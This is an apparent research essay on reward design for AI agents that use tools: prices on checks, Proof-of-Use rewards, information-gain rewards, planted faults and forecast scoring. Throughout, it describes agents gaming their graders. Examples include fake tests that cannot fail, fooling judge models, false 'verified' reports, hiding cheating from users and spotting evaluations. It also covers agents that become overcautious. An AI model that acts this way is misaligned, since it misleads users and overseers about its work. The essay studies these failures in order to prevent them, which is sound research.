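|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer from good evidence | 1 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.90 |
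| Right answer from memory, after a search the agent marks as unhelpful | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.63 |
| Wrong answer that misleading evidence supports | 1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.60 |
| Right answer from memory, no calls | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.30 |

Adding a search only for show more than doubles the reward for an answer the model already knew. Using the evidence earns even more, so the method does encourage agents to use what they find. But a wrong answer with good citations earns twice as much as a right answer from memory. That may be reasonable for a research agent whose users want sources, but a designer who also wants fewer calls needs to change the reward.

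One option is to leave the citation and evidence-swap scores out of the average when an agent makes no calls. A right answer from memory would then earn 0.9, the same as one with good evidence, while a wrong guess would earn nothing. With 0.01 deducted per search, the agent would gain from skipping a search only if it were at least about 99% sure of the answer. Searching just for show would no longer help it, because that earns 0.63 even before the deduction.

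### Results and ablations

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on two sets of multi-step research questions, HotpotQA and 2Wiki. They compared it with DeepResearcher+, their version of DeepResearcher, which has the same tools but is rewarded only for format and correctness. The table gives two scores out of 100, one from a judge model and one for word overlap with the reference answer (F1).

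| Question set | DeepResearcher+, judge | Proof-of-Use, judge | DeepResearcher+, overlap | Proof-of-Use, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 61.7 | 67.2 | 50.3 | 54.9 |
| 2Wiki | 67.4 | 78.0 | 61.2 | 68.3 |
| Natural Questions | 58.7 | 67.2 | 37.9 | 45.5 |
| TriviaQA | 82.1 | 89.6 | 76.0 | 77.6 |
| MuSiQue | 26.5 | 34.1 | 23.0 | 29.0 |
| Bamboogle | 70.4 | 74.6 | 68.9 | 69.5 |
| PopQA | 54.5 | 61.2 | 51.1 | 55.7 |

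Proof-of-Use did better on all seven sets, including the five it hadn't trained on, both by the judge's scores and by word overlap. The improvement was larger by the judge's scores on every set. On TriviaQA, it was 7.5 points by the judge and 1.6 by word overlap. The paper names only one outside judge, GPT-4o-mini, so the same model probably scored answers in both training and testing. The agent may have partly learned to write answers that this judge scores highly. Alternatively, word overlap may give too little credit for correct answers that are worded differently.

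The examples from GPT-5 could also explain part of the gain, because DeepResearcher+ started without them. They can't explain it alone, because a model that only imitated the examples, with no reinforcement learning, scored well below DeepResearcher+ by the judge, with 45.5 on HotpotQA and 35.2 on Bamboogle.

The trained Proof-of-Use agent also did better than DeepResearcher with unfamiliar tools. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, it scored 45.6 with a new medical search tool, against DeepResearcher's 38.9. Adding a tool that was useless for the task lowered Proof-of-Use's score to 43.9 and DeepResearcher's to 31.8. An agent that judges whether each result helped can abandon a useless tool, which an agent that ignores results has no reason to do.

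In the ablations, the researchers changed one part of the reward at a time and showed learning curves rather than final scores. Without the answer-support score, training became highly unstable and often collapsed in its later stages. With a fixed mix of support and correctness, the agent learned more slowly and levelled off lower. Using swapped evidence to test two steps per attempt instead of one made training steadier and improved the final result. This is the paper's main argument for the swap test, but it is indirect because the paper's discussion doesn't cover what happened when the researchers removed the test altogether.

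### Where coding tools fit

Ma and colleagues leave out coding and mathematics tools, arguing that the effects of such tools are directly observable. A program's failure shows up as a wrong value or an error, they argue, whereas an agent can easily ignore a document it has retrieved. This is true of a program that computes an answer, but less so of one that checks it. GPT-5.6 Sol's script ran without an error and gave the expected value, and a unit test that compares a number with itself always passes.

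Swapping evidence can still help with coding agents. In the folder example, a harness can alter the listing so that a script appears to need one of the old files, then check whether the agent still deletes it. The swap has to happen before the deletion and in a copy of the environment. For a unit test, the harness can change a pass to a failure and check whether the agent investigates. This exposes an agent that ignores test results, but not a test that can't fail, because a conscientious agent would investigate the altered result whether or not the original test could fail.

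### How agents could game Proof-of-Use

Training is likely to find the weak points of any remedy for fake checking. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that every frontier model it tested exploited flaws in how tasks specified success, and that reinforcement learning for reasoning substantially raised the rate of such exploits. The weak points of Proof-of-Use follow from what each of its rewards measures.

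*Citing without relying.* An agent can earn the full citation reward by approving every result and citing its first item. The evidence swap lowers the reward for this but doesn't stop it, because the only penalty is a swap score of 0. With a correct answer and a support score of 1, this agent would earn 0.67 at any stage of training, compared with 0.90 for actually using the results. That gap could be too small if real research also takes many more calls and each call reduces the reward.

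The swap test measures the probability of one word, so a model could learn to react to the swap only in its verdict. It could say yes to text on the right topic and no to anything else, then answer from memory in either case. It would get a high swap score without using the evidence. To detect this, a designer can continue the attempt after the swap and check whether the next action or the final answer changes. This takes far more computation, so the designer might do it for a small random share of attempts and for every kind of destructive write.

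Even if nobody exploits the swap test, it has the side effect of training the model to respond to text that looks relevant, whether or not the text is true. This happens because, when the verdict is no, the model scores higher if a plausible but possibly false passage changes its mind. The score also grows with the size of the change in probability, so a model that is 60% sure can score higher by reporting near certainty. A designer who wants to use the agent's confidence to decide when to check should measure that confidence separately.

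A support score rewards an answer for staying close to the cited text, so an agent can score well by copying a sentence that doesn't answer the question. The correctness score limits this, but it also comes from a judge model, and the agent in Meta's ARE experiments fooled such a judge with meaningless code. Scoring a sample of answers with a second judge model from another developer would show whether the agent has merely learned what one judge model scores highly. This works only if the second judge's scores are never used in the training reward.

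Calculator hacking might persist under all three rewards. The browser's answer to "12 × 35" would have an identifier, the model could cite it, and 420 would be fully supported. The model's verdict would also change if somebody replaced the browser's answer with unrelated text. But the model never looked up the 35, and a judge would detect this only if it checked every number in the model's answer for a source.

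### Rewarding the information gained at each step

Instead of asking the agent what helped, a designer can measure how much closer each call brought it to the right answer. De Sabbata and colleagues' reward for reasoning, which compares the probability of the right answer with and without the reasoning, extends naturally to tool calls. If *y* is the right answer and *hₜ* is everything in the agent's context after call *t*, the reward for that call is

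gₜ = log π(y | hₜ) − log π(y | hₜ₋₁)

Suppose an agent starts with a 20% probability of giving the right answer. Opening a page raises this to 60%, repeating the search leaves it at 60%, and checking a second source raises it to 90%. The rewards for these three actions are 1.10, 0 and 0.41. The repeated search gets no reward, so no separate rule about repeated calls is needed. A call whose result the agent ignores also gets no reward. By comparison, CARE-PO's evidence checklist gives credit as soon as an item appears in a tool result.

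The rewards add up to log 0.9 − log 0.2 = 1.50, which depends only on the starting and final probabilities, so the agent can't earn more by splitting one search into ten. If the designer counts only the gains, however, an agent could read something confusing that lowers the probability from 60% to 30%, reread the good page to restore it, and collect another 0.69 each time. The designer therefore has to keep the negative rewards, even though they look like a penalty for exploring.

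In the folder example, this reward would score the careful attempts higher in all twenty folders. An agent that expects one folder in twenty to contain a needed file starts with a 95% probability of the right decision in an ordinary folder. A listing raises that to nearly 100%, a gain of 0.05. In a folder with a needed file, the gain is about 3.0. Both gains exceed the listing's price of 0.01. GRPO's division by the standard deviation would then strengthen the habit of looking instead of weakening it.

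These figures assume that the agent estimates its chance of error realistically. If it starts out 99.9% sure that it is right, the listing gains only 0.001 in an ordinary folder, and the same price is enough to discourage the agent from running it. This reward, like De Sabbata and colleagues', ignores how much harm an error would do, so a penalty for damage is still necessary.

An agent could game this reward by reasoning itself into doubt before its first call, so that the call produces a larger gain. Measuring the first gain from the original prompt prevents this, because all attempts at a task share that prompt and a low starting probability gives none of them an advantage in GRPO. Measuring the probabilities with a frozen copy of the model also prevents it, but the copy might use evidence that the agent ignores.

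Leaked answers are a bigger problem. If the agent finds a file containing the expected answer, the probability jumps to almost 1 in a single call, and this formula scores that call as the best possible search. The designer must keep answer keys out of reach and inspect attempts in which one call produces nearly all the gain.

### Planting faults

A harness can avoid rewarding tests that can't fail by also running them on work that is wrong. Software engineers do this in mutation testing, where they make small deliberate errors in a program and count how many the tests detect. For an agent that writes tests, the reward could be the share of faulty versions on which its tests fail, or 0 if they also fail on a correct version. An empty test would earn 0 because it detects no faults, and a test that always fails would earn 0 because it fails on the correct version. A real test that detects seven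 out of ten faults would earn 0.7. In the case of GPT-5.6 Sol's script, changing the integral would have left the result the same, which would have shown that the check was fake.

For checks before a write, the designer can plant a hazard in the environment, such as a needed file in an otherwise ordinary folder. An agent that doesn't look, or that looks and ignores what it sees, will delete the file. The reward then depends on whether the file survives, so scoring doesn't require judging whether the agent listed the folder's contents sincerely.

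How many hazards to plant depends on the training method. In the first folder example, with a penalty of 0.01 per call and standard GRPO, each ordinary folder pushes the agent away from listing as strongly as each dangerous one pushes it towards listing, so more than half of the folders would need a planted file. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, slightly more than 1 in 100 is enough. The lower share is better because an agent trained with hazards in half its folders will expect far more of them than users' folders contain.

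According to the GPT-5.4 system card, OpenAI already does something similar, training agents to undo their own changes after long tasks while protecting simulated user work. GPT-5.4 was much better at this than earlier models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a related test, which inserts user changes into the task environment and measures whether the model overwrites them. One of its scores counts only attempts that also complete the task, so a model can't do well by leaving everything alone. GPT-5.6 Sol matched GPT-5.5 on that score. Neither card reports whether the models looked around more, but these methods reward protecting the user's work, however the agent does it.

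Agents could game planted faults by writing tests that detect any change to the code. For example, a test could compare the program's file with a stored copy of the original. It would fail on every faulty version and pass on the correct one, earning a perfect score without examining what the program does. The harness should therefore also run the tests on correct versions with different code, and give no reward if they fail there. Similarly, if every needed file in training has a recent date, the agent may learn to look only at dates. Varying the hazards and testing the agent on kinds kept out of training would show whether it has learned a general habit.

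Agents may also learn to check only where planted faults are likely. Williams and colleagues asked a GPT-5.2 model to tell tests from real use. It labelled as tests at least 98.9% of attempts from each group of standard evaluations, but only 5.4% of real conversations. Signs of a test included exam-style questions and requests for a file called solution.py. Planting faults in copies of real projects would give the agent fewer such cues.

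### False reports

A grader may reward false reports by accident. If it gives 0.05 more for writing "verified" than for admitting that the agent skipped the test, training will favour the claim whether or not it is true. Suppose the harness compares one report in ten with the log and recognises half of the false claims in those it examines. The penalty for a false claim then has to exceed 1 for honesty to score higher on average. If the harness compares every report, which it can do in training because it has all the logs, the penalty only has to exceed 0.1. The grader should never score an honest "I did not run this" below a false claim.

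The agent's reasoning can also help expose false claims. Forkast reports that GPT-5.6 Sol often left cheating out of its summaries for users while calling it cheating in its reasoning. But Ma and colleagues warn that monitoring reasoning can lead models to disguise it. It is safer to use the reasoning to measure how often false reports occur, and to base the penalty on the log.

An agent can evade a penalty for false reports by running an empty test, which makes its claim to have tested the change literally true. It can also say that the change "should work" and leave the user to assume that it checked. The designer can require the final report to list each check with the log entry that contains its result, and can run the listed tests on planted faults before giving credit for them.

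## Whether a price can tell wasted effort from useful caution

Whether a check is useful caution or wasted effort depends on what the agent had reason to expect before running it. A complete log records which checks the agent ran, and planted faults test whether those checks could have detected a problem, but neither shows what the agent had reason to expect.

Suppose two models each list an ordinary folder, find nothing anyone needs, and delete the old files. The first learned in an office where one such folder in twenty contains a needed file, and the second in an office where one in a million does. If a wrong deletion loses 10 points, listing the folder is worth about 0.5 points to the first model and 0.00001 to the second. The real cost of listing is 0.0044 points, so it is useful caution for the first model and wasted effort for the second. But the two trajectories are identical, so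 any reward calculated from the trajectory is the same for both. Statisticians call this an identification problem, because two different explanations fit the same data equally well.

Comparing many attempts with and without a search shows what searching adds on average, but it is a poor guide to whether a search helped on any single question. Wu and colleagues had each model answer every question once each way. GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 with no searches and 0.86 when it always searched, but 0.94 if somebody picked the better of the two answers each time. As the researchers point out, 0.94 is achievable only in hindsight. Some of the gain is probably luck, because GPT-5.5 ran at a setting where its answers vary from run to run, and the better of two varying answers beats the average even if the search does nothing. A designer who judged each search by comparing its two answers would therefore reward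 some lucky searches and penalise some sound ones.

### The case for a small uniform price

The agent separates useful checks from wasteful ones when it decides whether each is worth the price, so the price itself doesn't have to. In the deletion example, if every call is priced at 0.0044, wrong deletions are penalised by their full harm as often as that harm would occur in real use, and both models maximise their average reward, then the first model will list the folder and the other won't, even though the designer can't tell which is which.

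Economists have studied the same arrangement between a client and an expert, where the client can't observe the expert's research. Clark and Reggiani (2021), in *Contracts for acquiring information*, credit Demski and Sappington's *Delegated Expertise* (1987) with first working out incentives for it. In Clark and Reggiani's example, a risky asset returns 10 if its price rises and nothing if it falls, a safe asset returns 5 in either case, and the chance of a fall is two in three. Without research, the safe asset is the better choice. With perfect research, the average return is 6.67, so the research is worth 1.67. If the expert keeps all the returns and pays the client a fixed fee, the expert also gains 1.67 from perfect research and will do it whenever it costs less than that.

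Clark and Reggiani show that the adviser's incentives stay the same if the client adds or subtracts an amount that depends only on how the market turns out. GRPO similarly subtracts the group's average, which is the same for all attempts at a task.

The arrangement breaks down when an adviser can't cover a large loss, a constraint economists call limited liability. A grader that gives 0 for any failure limits an agent's losses in the same way. But a trainer can remove that limit, because reward isn't money and deducting 10 points can't bankrupt an agent. Much of what makes expert contracts difficult therefore doesn't apply to training.

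The reward for doing nothing still has to be right. *Delegation of Investment Decisions, and Optimal Remuneration of Agents* (Lindbeck and Weibull, 2017) models an expert who decides whether to invest a client's money. If the pay for not investing is too high, the expert never invests, and if it is too low, the expert always invests, in both cases without doing any research. Similarly, suppose an agent deciding whether to delete a file earns 1 for a right deletion, loses 10 for a wrong one, and has a 5% chance of being wrong if it doesn't check. A perfect check is worth 0.5 if leaving the file alone earns 0, 0.095 if it earns 0.9, and nothing if it earns 1.

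Raising the penalty to encourage checking can make the agent too cautious after it has checked. Demski and Sappington's basic point, as Clark and Reggiani summarise it, is that incentives for hidden research can also distort the decision that follows. After a check that catches 90% of errors, one passed file in 191 is still a mistake to delete. If the penalty for a wrong deletion is above 190, the agent does best to leave even the passed files alone. Malcomson's *Principal and Expert Agent* (2009) gives conditions under which encouraging research doesn't conflict with getting good decisions. A penalty equal to the real harm avoids the problem here, because the agent then leaves a file alone only when the user would want it to.

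### Rare errors

The argument for a small price depends on average outcomes, which a model can learn only from the attempts it makes. Suppose each unchecked deletion has a 0.1% chance of going wrong, independently of the others. A group of eight unchecked attempts then contains an error with probability 1 − 0.999⁸, or about 0.8%. In the other 99.2% of groups, only the price would distinguish a careful attempt from a careless one. The signal is even rarer when the hazard is part of the task, such as a needed file, because all eight attempts then share the same hazard, and it appears in only one group out of a thousand. If none of the attempts in that group checks for it, they all fail and the model learns nothing from that group under GRPO.

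A check that catches 90% of these errors prevents 0.0009 errors each time the agent runs it. At a price of 0.01, running it is worthwhile only if preventing an error is worth at least 0.01/0.0009, or about 11.1 times the reward for success. The penalty of 10 used so far, plus the 1 point the agent earns by correcting the error, adds up to 11, which is just too low. At the real cost of 0.0044, preventing an error needs to be worth only about 5 times the reward.

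A check can be very hard to learn even if it raises the average reward. Suppose preventing an error is worth 20 points, so that the check saves 0.018 points on average and has a price of 0.01, for a net gain of 0.008. The price shows up in the first pair of attempts, but the rare large losses make rewards so variable that it takes about 27,000 attempts with the check and as many without it before the net gain exceeds two standard errors.

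Under ordinary GRPO, punishing errors at their true cost doesn't work even in principle. If one attempt in a group of eight goes wrong, its score is −2.65 whether the penalty is 10 or 10,000, because a larger penalty raises the standard deviation in proportion. The size of the price also cancels in groups where every attempt succeeds, as in the first folder example. If half the attempts run the check, the total push against checking from groups without an error is more than 600 times the total push toward it from groups with an error. Lowering the price or raising the penalty doesn't change that ratio, as long as the price is above zero and the penalty is much larger than the price.

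Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, provides experimental evidence that this cancelling happens in real training. Wang gave agents in a text game of household chores a small bonus for predicting what they would observe next. In groups where every attempt failed, the bonus was the main difference between attempts. Wang tried three bonus sizes over a tenfold range, and the agent's success rate ended at 1% or below with each. Removing only the division by the standard deviation brought performance back to the level of training without the bonus. The attempts in these groups all failed rather than all succeeded, but the algebra is the same.

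The division isn't always this harmful. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) studies models that recommend items and are rewarded according to how many people, out of up to 40, named the same item. Dividing by the standard deviation can make one person's vote count as much as 40. Training diverged for one small model, but another trained normally when the researchers also controlled the length of its lists. They therefore call the amplification a worst case.

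Removing the price on checks is a more reliable remedy than tuning it. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) proves that with rewards of 0 and 1, the size of GRPO's update for a group is proportional to √(k(G − k))/G, where *k* of the *G* attempts are right. This value is zero when all attempts are right or all are wrong, and 0.33, two thirds of the maximum, when one of eight is wrong. Without a price, the agent can therefore still learn to check from the few groups that contain an error, as long as some attempts in those groups include checks, and the other 99.2% of groups produce no update that would discourage checking.

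### Making hazards more frequent in training

Rare failures are also a problem for people who train robots. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) describes a walking robot that fails in about 0.036% of simulated runs, so observing a hundred failures would take around 280,000 runs. The researchers reduce this number with importance sampling, which means they test dangerous situations more often than they occur and then weight each result to correct for this. *FIRE* (2022) uses the same method to train a system that has to prepare for server failures.

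The weight is the real frequency divided by the frequency in training. If 0.1% of real folders but 10% of training folders contain needed files, each folder with needed files gets a weight of 0.01 and every other folder gets a weight of 1.11. The weighted reward then has the same average as in real use but varies much less, so the gain of 0.008 can be detected after about 250 attempts of each kind instead of 27,000.

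These weights don't combine well with GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which has already removed the size of the loss. A weight of 0.01 would just make the dangerous folders count for a hundredth as much, so a designer who uses weights should drop the division. The weights also require an estimate of how often the error really happens, which is hard to get when the error is rare.

Leaving out the weights can make the agent too cautious. An agent that expects one folder in ten to contain a needed file will list folders it could have skipped, though each listing costs only about two cents. But a 10% chance of a needed file is above the one-in-eleven limit for deleting without a check, so an agent that can't check learns to delete nothing. In real use, where the chance is 0.1%, it gives up 0.989 points on every file. With the weights, the same training set would teach it to delete.

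### Paying for a forecast

A designer can reward the agent for what it does and also for accurately forecasting how likely the file is to be needed. A scoring rule sets the reward for a forecast based on the forecast and the actual outcome. The rule is proper if the forecaster gets the highest reward on average by stating its real belief. *Optimal Forecasting Incentives* (Osband, 1989) studies a forecaster who can buy more precision at a constant cost, when the client can verify neither the cost nor the precision. The reward then has to encourage both honesty and the right amount of research. Every proper rule encourages honesty, but some give a much stronger reason to gather evidence than others, as *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) points out.

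A common choice is the quadratic score,

S = B × [1 − (r − x)²]

where *r* is the forecast, *x* is 1 if the file is needed and 0 if it isn't, and *B* is the stake. A forecaster who honestly reports a probability *p* expects to lose B × p(1 − p) to uncertainty. A perfect check removes that loss, so it is worth p(1 − p) per unit of stake. A fake check can't change the forecast, so it earns nothing and the agent still pays the price of the call.

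| Chance of error | Perfect check | Check that catches 90% | Fake check | Most that any proper score from 0 to 1 can pay for a check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.205 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 5% | 0.0475 | 0.0425 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.1% | 0.0010 | 0.0009 | 0 | 0.001 |

The last column follows from a theorem in *Optimization of Scoring Rules* (Li, Hartline and colleagues, 2020). When an error is less likely than not, no proper score between 0 and 1 can make a perfect check worth more than the chance of error. If that chance is 0.1%, a check priced at 0.01 therefore needs a stake of at least 10 to be worth its price, whichever of these scores is used.

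The quadratic score's reward is close to the limit for perfect checks of unlikely errors but far below it for weak evidence. A check that moves a forecast from 50% to either 45% or 55% is worth 0.0025 under the quadratic score and 0.05 under the best score. That best score bends sharply at the forecast the agent would make without checking, so the designer has to know that forecast in advance. *Optimal Scoring Rule Design under Partial Knowledge* (2021) shows that the quadratic and logarithmic scores can be the best choice when the designer knows less.

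An agent that loses 10 points for a wrong deletion already has the strongest incentive to check that a stake of 10 allows, since a perfect check at a 5% chance of error is worth 0.5 points to it. The forecast is useful instead because it lets the designer see what the agent believed, which isn't in the log. If the agent forecasts a 5% chance of error before it lists the folder, the listing was useful caution, whatever the agent found. The designer should score the earlier and later forecasts separately against the truth, since rewarding the improvement between them would encourage the agent to exaggerate its initial doubt.

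Forecast scores already work in training language models. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) has a model state its confidence *q* along with each answer, and uses the reward

R = c − (q − c)²

where *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that is right with probability *p* and honestly says so earns p² on average. If a check raises *p* from 0.95 to 0.995, the reward rises by 0.0875, compared with 0.045 when only right answers count. Asking for confidence therefore nearly doubles what a check is worth under a grader that doesn't penalise errors.

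The results depend heavily on which score the reward uses. On a toy task, the model trained with the quadratic score got 34.4% of answers right, and its stated confidence was off by only 0.02 on average. With a logarithmic score, the model learned to give an invalid answer with zero confidence nearly every time, and its accuracy fell to 0. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* explains that the logarithmic score has no lower limit, so the penalty for being unsure can exceed the reward for a right answer. A model that is right 30% of the time would average −0.31 if it tried to answer and reported its confidence honestly, but 0 if it gave an invalid answer with zero confidence.

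### When forecasts stop working

*The outcome has to become known.* In the model in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026), the client pays only after both sides have observed the outcome. This condition is easy to meet in training if the designer planted the file. In real use, if the agent leaves a file alone, no one may ever learn whether it was needed, just as Lindbeck and Weibull's client usually can't find out what a rejected investment would have earned. A designer could compare several agents' forecasts instead, but copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so they could agree on a wrong forecast.

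The forecast also has to be about something the agent can't control. *Optimal Information Acquisition Under Intervention* gives the example of a forecaster who expects policymakers to steer an outcome to exactly 2%, and so has no reason to do any research. Similarly, an agent that has to predict whether a file will be lost can leave every file alone and predict no loss without looking at anything. It should instead have to predict whether somebody needs the file. Wang's agents also made prediction easier for themselves by retreating into situations where nothing unexpected happened. Their predictions became almost perfect, but they stopped completing tasks.

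*The forecast has to guide the action.* *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) finds that language models often fail to turn accurate beliefs into good actions, even when they have stated those beliefs. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes three cases in which a model moving through a grid correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then walked into it. Training on forecast scores alone could therefore produce an agent that accurately predicts a loss and then causes it. The harness can prevent this by blocking a deletion when the agent puts the chance of error above one in eleven. The agent gains nothing by understating the risk to get past this rule, because a deletion with a risk above that threshold loses points on average.

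Okcu and colleagues also tried to measure the model's beliefs without asking it. They trained small classifiers to read its beliefs about its position from its internal activity, and estimated from its choices how much it valued each position. From these they calculated how much the model would gain from knowing its true position. A designer could in principle use such a measurement to set prices, but it isn't accurate enough yet. The model could see the whole grid and its own place in it, so it had nothing to look up, yet the calculated value of information was still positive. It rose from 0.214 before the model reasoned to 0.314 afterwards. At least part of that value must come from the classifiers' uncertainty. On positions that weren't in their training data, the classifiers identified the right cell 35% of the time before the model reasoned and 13% afterwards.

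*A trained model isn't a rational expert.* The theory assumes an expert who works out which behaviour earns the highest score on average, and even human experts can depart from this. Liu and Saona describe an analyst who believes a project has a 75% chance of success and is scored by a quadratic rule with a stake of 100. An honest forecast earns 81.25 on average but only 43.75 if the project fails, while a forecast of 50% always earns 75, so a sufficiently cautious analyst will say 50%.

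A language model's departures from the highest-scoring behavior are less predictable, because training reinforces whatever happened to score well in the attempts it made. *IG-Search* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) rewards each search by how much its results raise the model's probability of the right answer, compared with random documents. When unhelpful searches carried their full penalty, the model could stop searching altogether, even though good searches would have earned more, so the paper reduces these penalties to a tenth. It also gives no reward for gains below 0.5, because a search that confirms what the model already knows is weak evidence that the query was good. Under that threshold, listing an ordinary folder would earn nothing, since it gains at most about 0.05. A listing would earn a reward only in the rare case that it turns up a needed file.

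### What each design can tell apart

| Design | What it can tell apart | What it treats alike |
|---|---|---|
| Free reads | Looking at something and changing it | The first listing and the fortieth |
| Small uniform price with the full penalty for errors | Checks worth more than the price and checks worth less, if errors are common enough to learn from | A check against a very rare error and a pointless one |
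| Allowance scaled to difficulty | Tasks the agent often fails and tasks it seldom fails | A harmless easy task and an easy task with a rare disaster in it |
| Reward for using evidence | Results that the agent relies on and results that it ignores | Information that prevents a disaster and information that settles a trivial point |
| Scored forecasts | Checks that improve the forecast and checks that don't | An agent that acts on its forecast and one that doesn't |

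Free reads and difficulty scaling don't evaluate individual checks. Of these designs, only the small price can weigh a check's benefit against its cost without querying the agent, and it depends most heavily on how often errors occur in training. A reward like the one in Proof-of-Use removes the benefit of ignoring results, but it can't show whether the agent needed to look.

A price can't tell wasted effort from useful caution in a single attempt, because a cautious agent and a wasteful one can leave the same record, and no formula applied to that record can separate them. For the habits an agent learns over many attempts, the main obstacle is expense. *Buying Opinions* (2025) proves that a client can write a contract under which an expert learns exactly what the client wants, out of everything that is feasible to learn, and reports it honestly. The equivalent for an agent requires enough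 hazards in training, a grader that knows the truth and a realistic figure for the harm, all of which are expensive but possible to obtain.

Hazards that nobody has thought of are an exception, because they appear in no training task. A check that would catch one earns no reward in training, just like a check that could never catch anything. Any price on reads therefore discourages both checks equally, however accurately the designer has calculated it. Keeping reads free at least gives the agent no reason to stop looking for such hazards.

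## Testing a pricing scheme before relying on it

A designer can't tell from a single trajectory whether a check was useful caution, but can see an agent's habits over a few hundred tasks. To measure these habits, the designer first counts the agent's reads, tests and writes separately during training. The designer then trains agents at several prices and gives them pairs of tasks, one with a hazard and one without. Finally, the designer tampers with the results of the agents' checks and repeats the tests in an unfamiliar environment.

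### Counting by type

The harness should log reads, tests and writes separately, because the total number of calls doesn't show which kind the agent cut. If an agent goes from 12 calls per task to 8 during training, it may have dropped four repeated searches, or it may have gone from 8 reads, 2 tests and 2 writes to 2 reads, no tests and 6 writes. The harness should also record whether each check came before or after the first write that can't be undone. Logging should start before the price takes effect and use the same set of tasks throughout.

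A test should count harm separately, using the log or the final state of the environment. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, ran two GPT-4.1 models through 2,160 simulated customer-service episodes and had two people label 120 of them. They confirmed 11 in which the agent made a change that the company's policy forbade, such as cancelling a reservation that didn't qualify. One language model judging the transcripts passed 10 or 11 of these, whether or not it had the policy document. The strongest judge passed 6 without the policy. With the policy, it failed all 11 but also failed most of the correct episodes.

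A simple rule that flagged episodes where an expected write didn't happen, or an unexpected one did, also caught all 11. But the rule doesn't check whether an expected write was the right one. It caught 24 of the 53 episodes that the labellers marked as wrong decisions about writing, while the benchmark's comparison with the correct final database caught 40.

### Sweeping the price

The next step is to train several agents from the same starting point at different prices and plot success, harm and the number of checks at each price. For listing a folder, the prices might be 0, 0.0044, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, with at least two training runs at each because runs differ by chance.

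Runs with checks disabled and with a check forced on every task give the plot two reference points. Wu and colleagues made the same comparison for web searches. Mistral-Small-3.1-24B never searched when it could choose, so it scored 0.70, the same as with search disabled. It scored 0.83 when forced to search every time.

The number of tool calls can stay level while their quality changes. *FaithEyes* (2026) rewards a vision model for tool calls that help it, and tests four reward sizes between 0.1 and 0.8. The paper's measure of faithful tool use rose until the reward reached 0.2 and then levelled off, but the model made about one call per question at every setting.

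The success rate can also stay the same. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026), researchers told coding agents to start or stop writing tests and compared 2,000 pairs of attempts. Success didn't change significantly for any of the four models, although resource use changed substantially for three. The tests may have been unnecessary for those repairs, but the result doesn't show that an agent can safely skip checks before a deletion.

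A designer should set the price below the point where the agent starts skipping checks before dangerous writes, rather than wait for the success rate to fall, because the fall may be too small to notice. If one folder in a thousand contains a needed file, an agent that stops listing folders loses only 0.1 percentage points of success, and a test would need thousands of folders to detect the drop.

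The sweep also has to include a price of exactly zero. Under ordinary GRPO, a tiny price can discourage checks as much as a larger one, as in the first folder example, so checking may drop sharply between zero and the lowest nonzero price and then stay level. A designer who started at 0.001 would miss the drop and might conclude that the price makes no difference.

### Pairs of tasks with and without a hazard

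A sweep shows how much an agent checks, but not whether it checks in the right places. Testing that requires pairs of tasks that differ only in a hazard and in a visible cue that the hazard is more likely. In the folder example, the hazardous version contains the template, and according to the project notes, which the agent reads first, monthly scripts open some files in this folder. The safe version has no template, and according to its notes, the scripts use a different folder. The cue doesn't identify the file, so the agent still has to look.

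Without a cue, the two versions of a task look identical until the agent checks, so even an agent with perfect judgement could check one version more often than the other only by luck. The pair can therefore measure how often an agent checks, but not how well it tells the versions apart. With 100 tasks of each version, an agent that checks half of them at random will show a gap between its two checking rates of at least 7 percentage points about one time in three, and at least 14 points about one time in twenty.

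The cue shouldn't be a perfect guide either, or the agent could leave every file alone whenever it sees the cue. Some folders should have the cue but no needed file, and checking them still counts as useful caution.

*SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that operate a computer through its screen, using 600 scenarios with safe twins. In one, the agent has to book a spa session for a pregnant client who, according to her record, should avoid water above 38 °C. The hot tub is at 40 °C in the hazardous version and 32 °C in the safe one. Results on the safe twins showed that some agents caused little harm because they did little work. Claude and GPT models caused harm in at most 3.6% of hazardous runs, but three of the five configurations completed only 24% to 66% of the safe tasks.

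General-purpose agents built on other models, such as DeepSeek and Qwen, completed at least 92% of the safe tasks but caused harm in 17.5% to 91.6% of hazardous runs. Agents opened the page with the decisive fact in at least 99.3% of the runs where it was on their path, so counting the pages they read would have made them look careful.

Two precautions make such tasks more trustworthy. *SayDo* (2026), which tests models that control robots, puts one or two innocuous tasks before each hazardous one, because models that met a hazard immediately often suspected a test. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) describes a task generator that runs a do-nothing agent on every variant and keeps a set of variants only if this agent fails exactly the requirements it failed on the original task. This check can reveal a grader that reports harm when the agent has done nothing.

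### An example with 100 tasks of each kind

Suppose three agents each work through 100 hazardous folders and 100 safe ones. A listing always saves the needed file, and an agent that skips the listing always deletes it.

| Agent | Hazardous folders checked | Safe folders checked | Total checks | Needed files lost | Success on all 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks nearly everything | 90 | 90 | 180 | 10 | 95% |
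| Follows the cues | 80 | 20 | 100 | 20 | 90% |
| Rarely checks | 30 | 5 | 35 | 70 | 65% |

The total number of calls doesn't show which cases an agent checks. An agent that checked a random half of each kind would also make 100 checks, but it would lose 50 files, compared with 20 for the agent that follows the cues.

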